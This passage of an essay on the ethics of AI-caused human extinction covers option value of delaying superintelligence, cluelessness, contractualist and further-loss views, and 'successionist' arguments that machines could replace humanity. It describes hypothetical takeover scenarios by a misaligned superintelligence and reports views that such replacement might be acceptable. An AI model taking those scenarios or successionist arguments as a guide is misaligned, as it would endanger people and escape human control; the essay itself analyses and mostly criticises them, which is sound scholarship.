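Probes bound for other galaxies would be easier to stop than probes bound for nearby stars. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away, so even the 98,000-light-year chase would end long before a probe got there. But a probe sent at 0.80 of light speed to a star 50 light years away would arrive after about 63 years, before the pursuer had left Earth, and could make copies of itself in the decades before the pursuer arrived. The pursuers would also have to find nearly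 all of the probes, which would be small, dark objects in empty space, and Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion plan would launch 1.5 billion of them.

People who settled space themselves could plan for changing their minds. The spacecraft in MacAskill's essay would build radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions. A misaligned machine would have no reason to give its opponents such a channel. People could reverse the machine's expansion only if they had first survived and regained control.

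### What people could learn by waiting

When a mistake would be permanent, there is an extra reason to wait. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked this out for decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness, as did the economist Claude Henry in the same year. Once people clear a forest for farmland, they can't restore the original forest. If they wait, they can learn what the forest is worth before they choose. Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open in this way.

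The same reasoning applies to releasing a superintelligence. Suppose, with invented figures, that it has a 70 per cent chance of being safe. Releasing a safe one now is worth 100, releasing a dangerous one is worth −200, and never releasing it is worth 0. Waiting one period reduces the value of a safe release to 80, but testers may learn something in the meantime.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
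|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 | 10 |
| Wait, and release only if a perfect test finds the system safe | 0.7 × 80 | 56 |
| Wait, with a test that misses half of dangerous systems | 0.7 × 80 − 0.15 × 200 | 26 |
| Wait, learn nothing and release anyway | 0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 200 | −4 |

If the developer can't wait, it should release the system, because releasing is worth 10 and not releasing is worth nothing. With a perfect test, waiting is worth 56. The OECD defines option value as the gain over the better of the two choices available today, so the option value here is 46. A test that never rejects a safe system only needs to catch about 23 per cent of dangerous ones for waiting to beat immediate release.

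The result depends on the loss being permanent. If people could switch off a dangerous system after losing only 20, releasing it now would be worth 64, and waiting would be a mistake even with a perfect test. The result also depends on people being able to learn more while they wait, because otherwise delay has a downside and no benefit.

A larger catastrophe increases the option value only up to a point. If the loss were 2,000 instead of 200, an immediate release would be worth −530, and the developer would rule it out. Waiting for the perfect test would still be worth 56, all of it from the chance of getting a safe superintelligence later. Someone who thinks the catastrophe would be enormous can therefore reject a release today without appealing to option value, but they need it to explain why they would rather wait than give up on superintelligence altogether.

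The OECD's evidence on how much option value matters in practice is mixed. Erwin Bulte and colleagues studied forest clearing in Costa Rica and found that option value mattered far less than more basic questions, such as what the forest was worth to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about improving the water in an Iowa lake, giving up a year's chance to learn more accounted for over three quarters of what respondents would pay. The Costa Rican result is a warning for anyone judging a release, since people disagree at least as much about what the far future is worth as about what a pause would teach.

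The timing of a pause matters too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models safety knowledge as losing value while AI becomes more capable. After capability has risen by ΔF, a fraction e^(−dΔF) of the knowledge still applies, where a higher d means that lessons carry over less well from one generation of models to the next. If d is 0.5 and capability rises by two units, only 37 per cent of the knowledge still applies. An early pause can make more of the later development safer, but its lessons have longer to go out of date. Researchers may learn more in a later pause, because stronger models can help them, but those lessons come too late for the development before it. If researchers learn at a constant rate and nothing goes out of date, the early pause is best. The model also includes the danger from systems that people go on using during a pause, so a pause in which researchers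 learn nothing adds to the risk.

### How waiting can close options

Waiting also has irreversible effects, because people whom a superintelligence might have cured die during the delay. The OECD describes a similar problem in climate policy. Governments can't recover money spent on cutting emissions, but if they wait too long to spend it, they permanently lose a stable climate. When both acting and waiting cause permanent losses, irreversibility alone doesn't settle whether to wait, and deciding requires comparing the losses.

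A ban on superintelligence could also become permanent. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause because development resumes automatically after a pause, while a moratorium lasts until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. This protects against restarting by default before people have learned enough, but the moratorium would never end if society never agreed to lift it.

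A law is still much easier to reverse than an extinction. If a ban has a 2 per cent chance of ending in any given year, it has a 64 per cent chance of ending within 50 years and an 87 per cent chance within a century. But those figures assume that repeal gets no harder over time. A worldwide ban might need inspectors, surveillance and a power strong enough to punish violators, and that power could use the same tools to entrench itself. The arithmetic of lock-in escape velocity could then apply, with the ban's enforcers as the rulers. If the chance of repeal started at 2 per cent and halved every year, the ban would have only about a 4 per cent chance of ever ending.

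*AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes an attempt to avoid this. Rodriguez and Cox summarise it as a verified deal between the United States and China to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a decade of solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible. Spreading power sensibly addresses the worry about enforcers, though a scenario cannot show that either country would agree to it. I think the danger of a permanent ban is a reason to design one carefully but only a weak reason to reject a ban altogether, because people living under a bad ban could at least keep trying to repeal it.

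### Whether the effects would wash out

All of this assumes that what people do now can affect the distant future. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that we can usually ignore very remote consequences because they shrink towards nothing, like the furthest ripples on a pond. If he was right, even a terrible release of a superintelligence would eventually hardly matter.

Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that the effects of even a small act don't shrink over time. Suppose you stop to help an old lady across the road. You both reach the next corner at a slightly different time, which delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is born, who does different things and has different descendants. What that person does will probably matter far more than the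 help you gave, and the number of people affected grows with each generation.

We also can't expect the good and bad effects to cancel out. If each effect adds or subtracts one unit at random, the total is as likely to be good as bad, but it is unlikely to stay near zero. Its typical distance from zero after n effects is √n, which is 100 after 10,000 effects and 1,000 after a million.

Small acts have lasting effects, although nobody can direct them toward a chosen outcome. MacAskill needs something stronger to answer the wash-out objection, so he looks for effects that could easily have gone another way, that last for a good part of civilisation's future, and that change what we should expect the future to be worth. Extinction clearly lasts, and so does lock-in if its mechanisms work. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the possibility of lock-in to argue against the claim that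 only efforts to prevent existential catastrophe have lasting effects.

It is harder to show that people can steer such effects in a good direction. In his follow-up for Forethought, *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill lists things people could do but cautions that he has not vetted them deeply.

### Whether anyone can tell good effects from bad

Helping an old lady might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the next century. James Lenman concluded from facts like this that we are almost entirely clueless about the consequences of what we do. Greaves grants that we can never be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will turn out better than another, but we can still compare their expected values. For every way that helping her could lead to a dictator, there is an equally plausible way that walking past her could. If we give both the same probability, they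 cancel out, and the help itself determines which act has the higher expected value.

Lenman rejects that step because it relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no more evidence for one than for another. The principle can give contradictory answers. Suppose somebody is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know nothing about the colours of the covers. The probability that the book is red seems to be one half if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but one in ten if you list ten colours. Greaves replies that this only shows that the principle needs restricting. Doctors rely on something like it whenever they interpret a medical trial, since they have to assume some starting probabilities. Her reply is convincing for the old lady, where the two stories match exactly.

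People have specific reasons to think that releasing a superintelligence would make the far future better, such as an end to disease and protection against other dangerous technologies. They have quite different reasons to think that it would make the far future worse, and no agreed way to weigh the two sets. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Saving children also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments on both sides about whether that is good. No principle of indifference requires the probabilities to be equal just because the arguments are inconclusive. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails, so that even the simple cases raise the problem.

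Complex cluelessness can be represented by a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. Suppose the evidence shows only that the superintelligence in the table has between a 50 and a 90 per cent chance of being safe. The expected value of releasing it now then ranges from −50 to 70, while never releasing it has a value of 0. Greaves considers three rules for such cases. A permissive rule allows an act unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range, so it allows both releasing and refusing. A strict rule forbids an act if some alternative is better at any probability in the range, so it forbids both. On the rule she finds most promising, it is indeterminate which of them is allowed.

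If people can wait and use the perfect test, waiting is worth between 40 and 72. It beats immediate release at every probability from 50 to 90 per cent, so even the permissive rule forbids releasing the system now. This advantage depends on the test's accuracy. If the test misses half of the dangerous systems, immediate release is again the better choice at 90 per cent. Still, people can sometimes know they should wait without knowing whether the release would be good.

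The problem partly applies to extinction too. In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen applies the permissive rule to efforts to reduce the risk of extinction. He concludes that no compelling decision theory both takes the long term seriously and admits how deep our uncertainty is while still supporting the usual priorities of effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their resources. Calling extinction bad for the far future requires judging that a human future would be better than whatever replaced it. MacAskill adds that anyone who thinks it hopeless to compare the values of different civilisations cannot also be confident that a civilisation of machines would be worse than ours. Scepticism about the long run would therefore remove the objection that an AI takeover would lead to a worse civilisation, along with the other objections.

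Uncertainty about the distant future would not remove the objection to a superintelligence killing everyone alive today. About 8 billion people would die, and we can foresee that without predicting the next billion years.

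## Working out whom human extinction would wrong

Killing a single person plainly wrongs that person. But if a superintelligence killed everyone on Earth in the same instant, without pain or warning, nobody would suffer or grieve, and nobody would be left to be worse off. The killing might therefore seem to wrong no one, and so not to be wrong if an act is wrong only when it wrongs someone.

### Whether a painless death harms the person who dies

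Epicurus raised the same puzzle about a single death more than two thousand years ago. While a woman is alive, her death has not happened, and once it has, she no longer exists, so there seems to be no time at which death harms her.

The usual answer, called the deprivation account, is that death harms people by taking away the good life they would otherwise have had. A woman who dies at thirty and would have lived happily to eighty loses fifty good years. She doesn't have to notice the loss to be harmed by it, just as someone is poorer if a lawyer cheats them out of an inheritance they never hear about. The harm also doesn't have to happen at a particular time, because it lies in the difference between the life she had and the longer one she would have had.

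This account applies equally to one death and to eight billion. If the average person alive today has forty good years left, instant extinction would deprive people of 320 billion good years. An ordinary death also hurts the victim's loved ones. Killing everyone at once would leave no one to grieve, but it would not reduce what each victim loses.

The account makes the harm depend on what would have happened otherwise. If an asteroid were going to kill everyone tomorrow, a superintelligence that killed everyone today would deprive each person of only one day. A developer convinced that some other technology would soon destroy humanity could therefore argue that releasing a lethal superintelligence would do little harm. But few people would excuse a murderer because his victim was going to die the next morning, so deprivation can't be the only thing wrong with killing.

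Torres (2025) points out in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that how we judge instant extinction may depend on whether we accept Epicurus's view that death does not harm the person who dies. Anyone who accepts it must also say that shooting a hermit in his sleep does him no harm. Most people would sooner reject Epicurus's argument than accept that conclusion. The puzzle also applies to death in general, so it gives no special reason to be relaxed about extinction.

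### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres separates Going Extinct, the process by which humanity dies out, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be bad, at least insofar as it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. People disagree about whether Being Extinct also matters.

On an equivalence view, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves, and "extinction" is just the name for the catastrophe with the highest possible death toll. On a further-loss view, the state of Being Extinct is also bad in itself, because of everything that will now never happen. Pro-extinctionists think Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist.

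Kellis and Torres (2025), in *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?*, illustrate the disagreement with two imaginary worlds, one with 11 billion people and the other with 10 billion. The same catastrophe kills 10 billion people in each, leaving a billion survivors in the first world and none in the second. If one man caused both catastrophes, an equivalence theorist would say that he did no additional wrong in the second world by ending humanity, while a further-loss theorist would say that what he did there was far worse.

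Torres also imagines several ways a superintelligence might end humanity. In one, it convinces everyone, with good arguments and no coercion, that having children is wrong, and the species dies out over 120 years.

| What the superintelligence does | Equivalence view | Further-loss view | Most pro-extinctionists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades everyone to stop having children | Not bad | Very bad, because the future is lost | Very good |
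| Kills everyone violently | Extremely bad | Extremely bad, mainly because the future is lost | The killing is very bad, but the empty world is an improvement |
| Kills everyone instantly and painlessly | Bad, if death harms the person who dies | Very bad, whatever one thinks about death | Bad, if death harms the person who dies, but the empty world is an improvement |

The top row assumes that people can freely consent to something a superhuman persuader has talked them into.

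Further-loss theorists disagree about what the loss would be. For utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible, it is the happy lives that would never begin. Others care more about unfinished work, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe, or about losing what may be the only beings anywhere that can act for moral reasons. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks valuing something involves wanting it to last, so the end of singing, friendship and jokes would be a loss to anyone who values them now.

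If the loss includes all future happiness, the deaths become a minor part of the objection. Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage wrote in 2013 that the painful deaths of billions would be "by far, not the worst thing about human extinction", because the absence of future generations would be worse. Singer seems to have moved away from this view since. On this view, extinction by choice would also be wrong. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Kellis and Torres worry that health workers who agreed might restrict contraception if the population were collapsing. That restriction doesn't quite follow from the view, because something can be a terrible loss without anyone having the right to force other people to prevent it.

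Pro-extinctionists have a similar problem in reverse. David Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. An empty world would then be better than ours. Benatar accepts extinction only through people choosing not to have children, not through killing. But by his argument, if humanity might otherwise last for millions of years, a massacre could prevent more suffering than it caused. Pro-extinctionists who condemn the massacre therefore need a rule against killing that doesn't depend on adding up the results. Most of them have one, but Torres mentions an exception, the Gaia Liberation Front, which has called for somebody to exterminate humanity with engineered diseases.

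Torres is, with some qualifications, an equivalence theorist, but thinks human extinction could be worse than an equally deadly catastrophe that left survivors. People comfort each other in bad times by saying it isn't the end of the world. If they knew it was, they might feel a despair that no earlier disaster has caused. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) even calls extinction-causing catastrophes different in kind from others. An equivalence theorist can say this only if the difference lies in what people go through as they die, so the claim wouldn't apply to a machine that killed everyone without warning.

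### Which complaints count for a contractualist

Torres mostly asks whether extinction would be bad. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, asks what could make it wrong, and considers four possible reasons:

- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause existing people to suffer pain or death.
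- It would cause various psychological traumas.

She argues that a contractualist can accept only two reasons against human extinction, which are that it would cause pain or death and that it would cause psychological trauma. Her contractualism comes from T. M. Scanlon, who lets people reject a principle only because of what it would do to them or to some other individual. They can't appeal to impersonal values, such as the universe being a poorer place without art, so the loss of civilisation isn't a reason in its own right. A composer could still complain that she would spend her last years writing music for no one, but that complaint is about her own life and counts as psychological trauma.

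Finneron-Burns argues that human extinction would not wrong people who never come to exist, because wronging people means failing to take their interests into account, and someone who never exists has no interests. If we follow a principle that allows us not to create a certain person, that person will never exist to be burdened by it.

Her argument gives a simple answer to the puzzle about instant extinction. Everyone who would die is alive when the developer decides whether to release the machine. At that point, any of them can reject a principle that allows others to kill them, so it doesn't matter that nobody could complain afterwards. Contractualists don't usually add complaints together, and they don't need to here, because one person's objection to being killed is enough.

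The argument also implies that extinction would not be wrong if it imposed nothing on living people against their will, because nobody could then reasonably reject a principle that allowed it.

### Whether possible people can complain

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) broadly agree with Finneron-Burns about why extinction would wrong the living. But they deny that contractualism requires us to ignore possible people, those who would exist only if we acted in a certain way.

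We can wrong people without harming them. A host who serves cake to an allergic guest without reading the label wrongs the guest even if the cake turns out to be safe. One argument for including people who will never exist is that we might wrong them without harming them too. Beard and Kaczmarek report Finneron-Burns's reply that a complaint has to come from a position that an actual person could occupy. The guest was in such a position, but nobody is ever in the position of not existing.

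A bolder approach treats never existing as equal in value to a life that is neither good nor bad. Everyone who misses out on a good life would then be worse off. But nearly everything we do affects who comes into existence. Whatever principle we followed, some possible person could object that it had left them out, so hardly any principle would be acceptable.

Beard and Kaczmarek prefer an idea from Derek Parfit's last paper, which says that existing can be good for someone without being better for them than never existing. Suppose a possible woman, Ana, would have a happy life if she were born. Never being born isn't worse for her, because she then never exists. But if we choose that outcome, we choose one with nothing good for her when we could have chosen one that was good for her. Ana therefore has a complaint, if failing to benefit someone can be grounds for one.

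Parfit was trying to solve the non-identity problem, which arises because many choices change who will be born. Suppose that a superintelligence takes power and leaves people alive but permanently poor. Like the delay from helping the old lady across the road, the upheaval changes which children are conceived, so after a century or so nobody alive would have existed without it. Say that their lives are worth 50 each, and that different people would otherwise have lived lives worth 80. The takeover didn't leave any of the people living at 50 worse off, since they would never have lived without it, yet something seems to have gone badly wrong.

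Under Parfit's wide person-affecting principle, an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than another outcome would have, even if the people are different. Lives worth 50 are a smaller benefit than lives worth 80, so the takeover is worse in that respect. Extinction is worse still, because it gives future people no benefit. Anyone who uses the principle to object to a permanently poor future needs a separate reason not to apply it to extinction.

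Finneron-Burns also objects that existence is something a person needs before she can have interests, not an interest itself. Beard and Kaczmarek reply with the case of a child whose life would be nothing but agony. Most people think we would wrong her by creating her, so at least some complaints can be about having been brought into existence. Her case differs from Ana's, though, because the child would exist and could complain about what we did, while Ana could complain only if we had chosen differently. Beard and Kaczmarek think that insisting on this difference begs the question. But most people's intuitions about having children follow it, and neither side has an argument that should persuade the other.

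Another contractualist, Johann Frick, defends the idea that adding a happy person to the world is neither good nor bad in itself. He borrows John Broome's example of road safety. When governments decide how much to spend on it, they count the people who would otherwise die in accidents but not the descendants those people will go on to have. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that governments leave the descendants out because nobody can predict how their lives will go, and point out that people do count future wellbeing when they judge genetic research meant to prevent disabilities. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the research changes how well future people live, and someone can care about that without thinking it good to add more people.

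Counting the complaints of possible people would change contractualism less than one might expect. Beard and Kaczmarek allow that the claims of people who exist could take priority, which would leave a couple free not to have children. And if contractualists compare complaints one at a time, it makes no difference whether extinction prevents a thousand possible people from existing or 10⁵⁸, because each has the same fairly weak complaint. Beard and Kaczmarek claim to show only that a contractualist may accept such complaints, not that one must.

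### Whether humanity itself could be the victim

Frick thinks extinction would be wrong for a reason that doesn't depend on possible people. He holds that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, because of its capacities for language, moral thought, art and science. We can respond to that value by protecting humanity, just as people protect great monuments without wanting to build more. Frick can therefore object to extinction without holding that anyone should create as many people as possible.

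Finneron-Burns replies in *‘Humanity’* that humanity is more like a forest than a monument. A forest lasts only if new trees replace the old ones, and humanity lasts only if people keep having children, so protecting humanity does commit us to creating at least some new people. She also doubts that writers on extinction agree about what humanity is. If a catastrophe left one man and one woman who could never rebuild the population, the species would not be extinct, but most people would say that humanity was finished. The same might be true if a virus took away everyone's ability to reason.

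A superintelligence might create such a case by keeping a few hundred people in a reserve. A biologist would say that the species had survived, though Frick could hardly say that humanity was flourishing. But if humanity is defined by a set of abilities, it might also continue without any humans, perhaps as machines. Frick also has to give up one of Scanlon's restrictions, because the value of humanity as a whole is not any one person's complaint. His view explains why ending humanity would be wrong, but not whom it would wrong.

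### Comparing near-extinction with extinction

Parfit devised the best-known test of these views. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is obviously the best outcome and the death of everyone the worst. He asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and the first war or the one between the two wars.

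Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, though he expected most people to disagree. With 8 billion people alive, the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion and the larger one another 80 million. If only deaths matter, then, the difference between peace and the smaller war is 99 times as great as the difference between the wars. But the survivors of the smaller war could rebuild. Carl Sagan estimated that humanity could have 500 trillion more members if it lasted another 10 million years at a steady population. If we count them, killing the last 1 per cent would end or prevent about 63,000 times as many lives as killing the first 99 per cent would end.

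Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered 99 per cent to 80 per cent, so that recovery would seem plausible. Participants ranked the outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe as best and total extinction as worst then said which difference was greater. Anyone who chose the difference between 80 and 100 per cent counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

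Schubert and colleagues randomly assigned 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults and 196 University of Oxford students to different versions of the question. One version was about zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. A third reminded participants to think about the long-term consequences. In the "utopia" version, humanity would enjoy a very long and wonderful future unless everyone died. The researchers also gave the plain and utopia versions to 71 people whose main cause was reducing existential risk. The table shows the share of each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

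| Version of the question | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People working against existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that Parfit was right about most people, who focus on the immediate victims of extinction and neglect its long-term consequences. The zebra and reminder results support this conclusion, but the sterilisation result gives weaker support because the difference from the plain version was not statistically significant among American participants.

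The experiments don't show that people would side with Parfit if they thought harder. Even after the reminder, only half of the British participants and two-fifths of the Americans found extinction uniquely bad. Among the public, clear majorities did so only in the utopia version, which told them the future would be wonderful. In a separate survey of 183 Americans by the same team, the average participant expected the future to be only about as good as the present. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to agree with Parfit. That is suggestive, but reflective people can be wrong about ethics too.

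The American and Oxford results are the team's own replications. A later project with one author in common, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), asked people in the United States and China whether extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, but did not repeat the comparison. In each of three surveys, between 66 and 70 per cent said yes, 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. On average, participants considered extinction bad whether or not it was painful, but worse if it was. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. Many people therefore seem to hold a further-loss view of some kind without ranking the lost future above the deaths.

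Parfit's comparison also assumes that survivors can recover. They might after a nuclear war, but if a misaligned superintelligence killed 99 per cent of people and remained in control, the other 80 million might never be able to. In that case, a further-loss theorist would consider the deaths of 99 per cent almost as bad as extinction.

### The dead, animals and extraterrestrials

Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that extinction would wrong people who are already dead. Earlier generations gave up their lives, health and livelihoods for posterity, and ending humanity would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. If this is right, extinction would be wrong even if everyone alive agreed to it. Finneron-Burns (2021) objects in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice, and that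 the argument relies on an unsupported assumption about the benefits of coming into existence.

Suppose a soldier died in 1944 so that his children could live in freedom. They did, and nothing that happens now can change that. Human extinction would defeat part of his purpose only if he died for every generation to come, and few people have looked that far ahead. The argument that extinction would wrong the dead is more persuasive for those who worked on projects that only later generations could finish. Even then, the wrong seems slight compared with killing everyone alive.

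Animals are much clearer victims. A machine that turned the Earth's surface into factories would kill nearly all of them, and many would suffer first. This case is awkward for contractualism because an animal can't accept or reject a principle, though a human could object on its behalf. Any view on which suffering is bad, no matter whose it is, can count the animals directly. But some environmentalists argue that other species would be better off without us, and if a superintelligence killed only humans and left the biosphere alone, its effect on animals might well count in its favour.

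Life on other planets would be at risk if a superintelligence sent out probes that took planets apart for material. Nobody has found any such life, but if it exists, it counts even on the person-affecting view, because aliens in a distant galaxy will exist whatever we do, at least until our probes arrive. The non-identity problem doesn't arise for them either, because nothing on Earth affects which of them are born before then. If Hanson and colleagues are right about how common alien civilisations are, someone who gives no weight to possible humans could still conclude that most victims of an expanding superintelligence would not be human. If a probe took a planet apart before aliens evolved there, the aliens who would have evolved would not count on the person-affecting view.

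### Views that condemn the act without counting future lives

On nearly every view discussed here, a developer who knowingly released a superintelligence that would kill everyone would act wrongly, even without counting future lives. Equivalence theorists can point to the suffering and the early deaths, and contractualists can point to the objection that anyone alive could make. Most pro-extinctionists think it wrong to kill people to bring about extinction. Making the deaths instant and painless would help the developer's defence only if Epicurus was right that death is not a harm, and even then a contractualist could argue that people are entitled to refuse to let others kill them.

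Those objections would not apply if a superintelligence only persuaded everyone to stop having children. Anyone who called that wrong would have to appeal to possible people, the value of humanity or the sacrifices of the dead, all of which are much more controversial than the wrongness of killing.

Leaving out future lives makes a bigger difference when the developer is gambling than when it kills knowingly. The earlier release with a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone was still a net gain when only people now alive were counted. Someone who adds up lives this way would condemn knowingly killing everyone but allow that gamble.

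## Asking whether a machine civilisation could make up for the loss

People who object to extinction because of the future lives it would prevent must also ask who might live instead. If a superintelligence killed everyone and then filled the galaxies with happy machines, there would be many future lives, though none would be human. Some people think that a successor civilisation, meaning a machine civilisation that continues after humans have died out or lost control, could make up for our extinction or even be an improvement.

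The idea is older than today's AI companies. In 1987 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote of machines "in whom we can take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants", as Wright (2026) recounts in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares report that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training machines by reward, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed us all. They add that he finds it arrogant to think our form should last for ever.

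Journalists have started calling such people AI successionists. Torres (2026) objects in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label leaves out people who reject replacement by AIs but want the biological species to be replaced by humans whose minds have been uploaded to computers.

### The argument for replacement

The argument usually starts from total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering. It has four premises:

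1. A good life is worth the same whatever species lives it.
2. Machines could have good lives.
3. There could be vastly more of these machines than there could ever be humans, or each could be far happier.
4. A superintelligence that wiped out humanity would go on to build a civilisation of them.

If all four are true, human extinction could lead to a better outcome than human survival. The difference might be very large, since Bostrom estimates that 10⁵⁸ digital lives are possible, which is 10²³ times his estimate of 10³⁵ for biological lives.

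Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, uses a more cautious version against utilitarians who want to delay AI. They usually argue that extinction would destroy nearly all the value the future could hold, while delay would only postpone that value, so even a small cut in the risk is worth a long wait. Barnett thinks this argument works for an asteroid, which would leave nothing behind. But an AI that killed us might still build an intergalactic civilisation. Anyone who counts that as losing almost everything must believe either that the machines' lives would be worth little or that the human species matters for its own sake. Barnett suspects that most people rely on the second belief, which isn't utilitarian.

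He doesn't deny that a utilitarian could defend delay, for example by arguing that the machines might not be conscious or might suffer terribly. But he objects that people seldom give evidence for such claims. He also agrees that everyone's death would be terrible for the people who died, but compares it to the way each generation dies and leaves the world to the next.

To test how much people care about the species, Barnett imagines two futures. In one, everyone alive gets another hundred years in utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens inherit the world. In the other, everyone gets two hellish years and a painful death, and a new set of humans takes over. He expects most people to prefer the first. They probably would, but the first future also gives them ninety-eight more years and much less pain, so their choice would show only that they care about more than the survival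 of the species.

Barnett is right that the usual argument for delay depends on a premise about what a machine civilisation would be worth. His critics reply that he needs such a premise too, and that children share far more of their parents' values than an AI is likely to. He answers that we know too little to say whether the machines' civilisation would be better or worse than ours, so we should suspend judgement. But there are reasons to expect it to be worse, and most of them don't depend on favouring humans.

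### Whether the objection is only prejudice

Many people who reject replacement agree that species doesn't matter in itself. In their page on the values of other entities, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they care about minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours. They even think humanity should build a superintelligence someday. But they expect the first one to seize every resource within reach and leave no room for any other kind of mind. So anyone who wants a future with many strange civilisations has a reason to keep such a machine from taking over.

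Barnett suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in these arguments to see whether they still sound fair. The test works well against someone who cares only about human DNA, but less well against someone who values friendship and curiosity, would value them equally in a machine, and doubts that the machine would have them.

The argument also needs more than equal treatment of species. Someone who believes that a machine's pain matters exactly as much as her own can still deny that anyone has a reason to create happy machines. On the person-affecting view, machines that would exist only if humanity died out are no worse off if they never exist, so their happiness can't make up for anybody's death. Replacement is an improvement only if the impersonal view is correct, and many people reject that view for reasons unrelated to AI.

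### Whether the machines would be conscious and happy

A utilitarian would see no value in a cosmos full of machines if none of them felt anything. In *Losing the Future*, another page on their website, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that consciousness will prove unnecessary for intelligence, just as Deep Blue didn't need it to play chess. If a superintelligence doesn't need feelings either, it has no reason to build machines that have them, and it might remove its own if they interfered with its goals.

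Many effective altruists hold that consciousness depends on what computations a system performs, not on what it is made of. This view supports the claim that some machine could be conscious, but not that the machines a superintelligence would actually build, perhaps to make paperclips, would perform the right computations. Asking the machines whether they are conscious won't settle the question, because a system that has learned from human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any.

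Yudkowsky and Soares argue that happiness, like any feature of minds, will be common in the distant future mainly if something wants it to be. Humans want happiness to exist and would probably take some with them into space, but nobody knows of a reason why today's training methods would produce a machine that wants the same. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the chance a superintelligence would care about consciousness is significantly less than 50 per cent, and that the chance it would care about happy experiences is lower still. They would not be shocked, though, by a machine that valued both.

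Suppose a machine filled the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, all feeling as much of it as possible for ever. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would be a tragedy compared with a future of people who love one another and do different things from day to day. A utilitarian who values only pleasure would disagree, and no fact about machines could settle that dispute.

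We can combine these doubts in a calculation, using invented figures. Suppose a future run by humans is worth 100. Also suppose that if a misaligned superintelligence takes over, there is a 70 per cent chance that nothing it builds is conscious (worth 0), a 20 per cent chance of a happy machine civilisation (worth 100), and a 10 per cent chance of a miserable one (worth −100). The takeover then has an expected value of 10, which is 90 per cent less than the future run by humans. For the takeover's expected value to reach 100, the happy civilisation would have to be worth 550.

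A utilitarian might think a machine civilisation could more than make up for the loss, because it could contain so many digital minds. But people could also create digital minds if they stayed in control, so the fair comparison is between the ones humans would choose to create and the ones a misaligned machine would. Barnett points out that most humans aren't utilitarians and might prefer a small, rich population to a huge one. An effective altruist who disagrees with him replies that a minority might be enough. If 90 per cent of people spent their wealth on things like land on Earth, the other 10 per cent could buy most of the computing power in space cheaply and use it to create good lives. This is speculative too, but we know that some humans want to do it, and we don't know whether a misaligned superintelligence would.

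### Suffering on a cosmic scale

Some researchers use the term "s-risk" for the possibility of suffering on an astronomical scale. A superintelligence might predict what people will do by simulating them in enough detail that the simulated people can feel pain. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such minds "mind crime". A superintelligence might also run its factories with conscious workers that it has no reason to treat well. If there were several superintelligences, one could threaten to torture minds that another cared about.

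If one in a million of Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ digital lives were miserable, that would be 10⁵² miserable lives, or more than 10⁴² for every person alive today.

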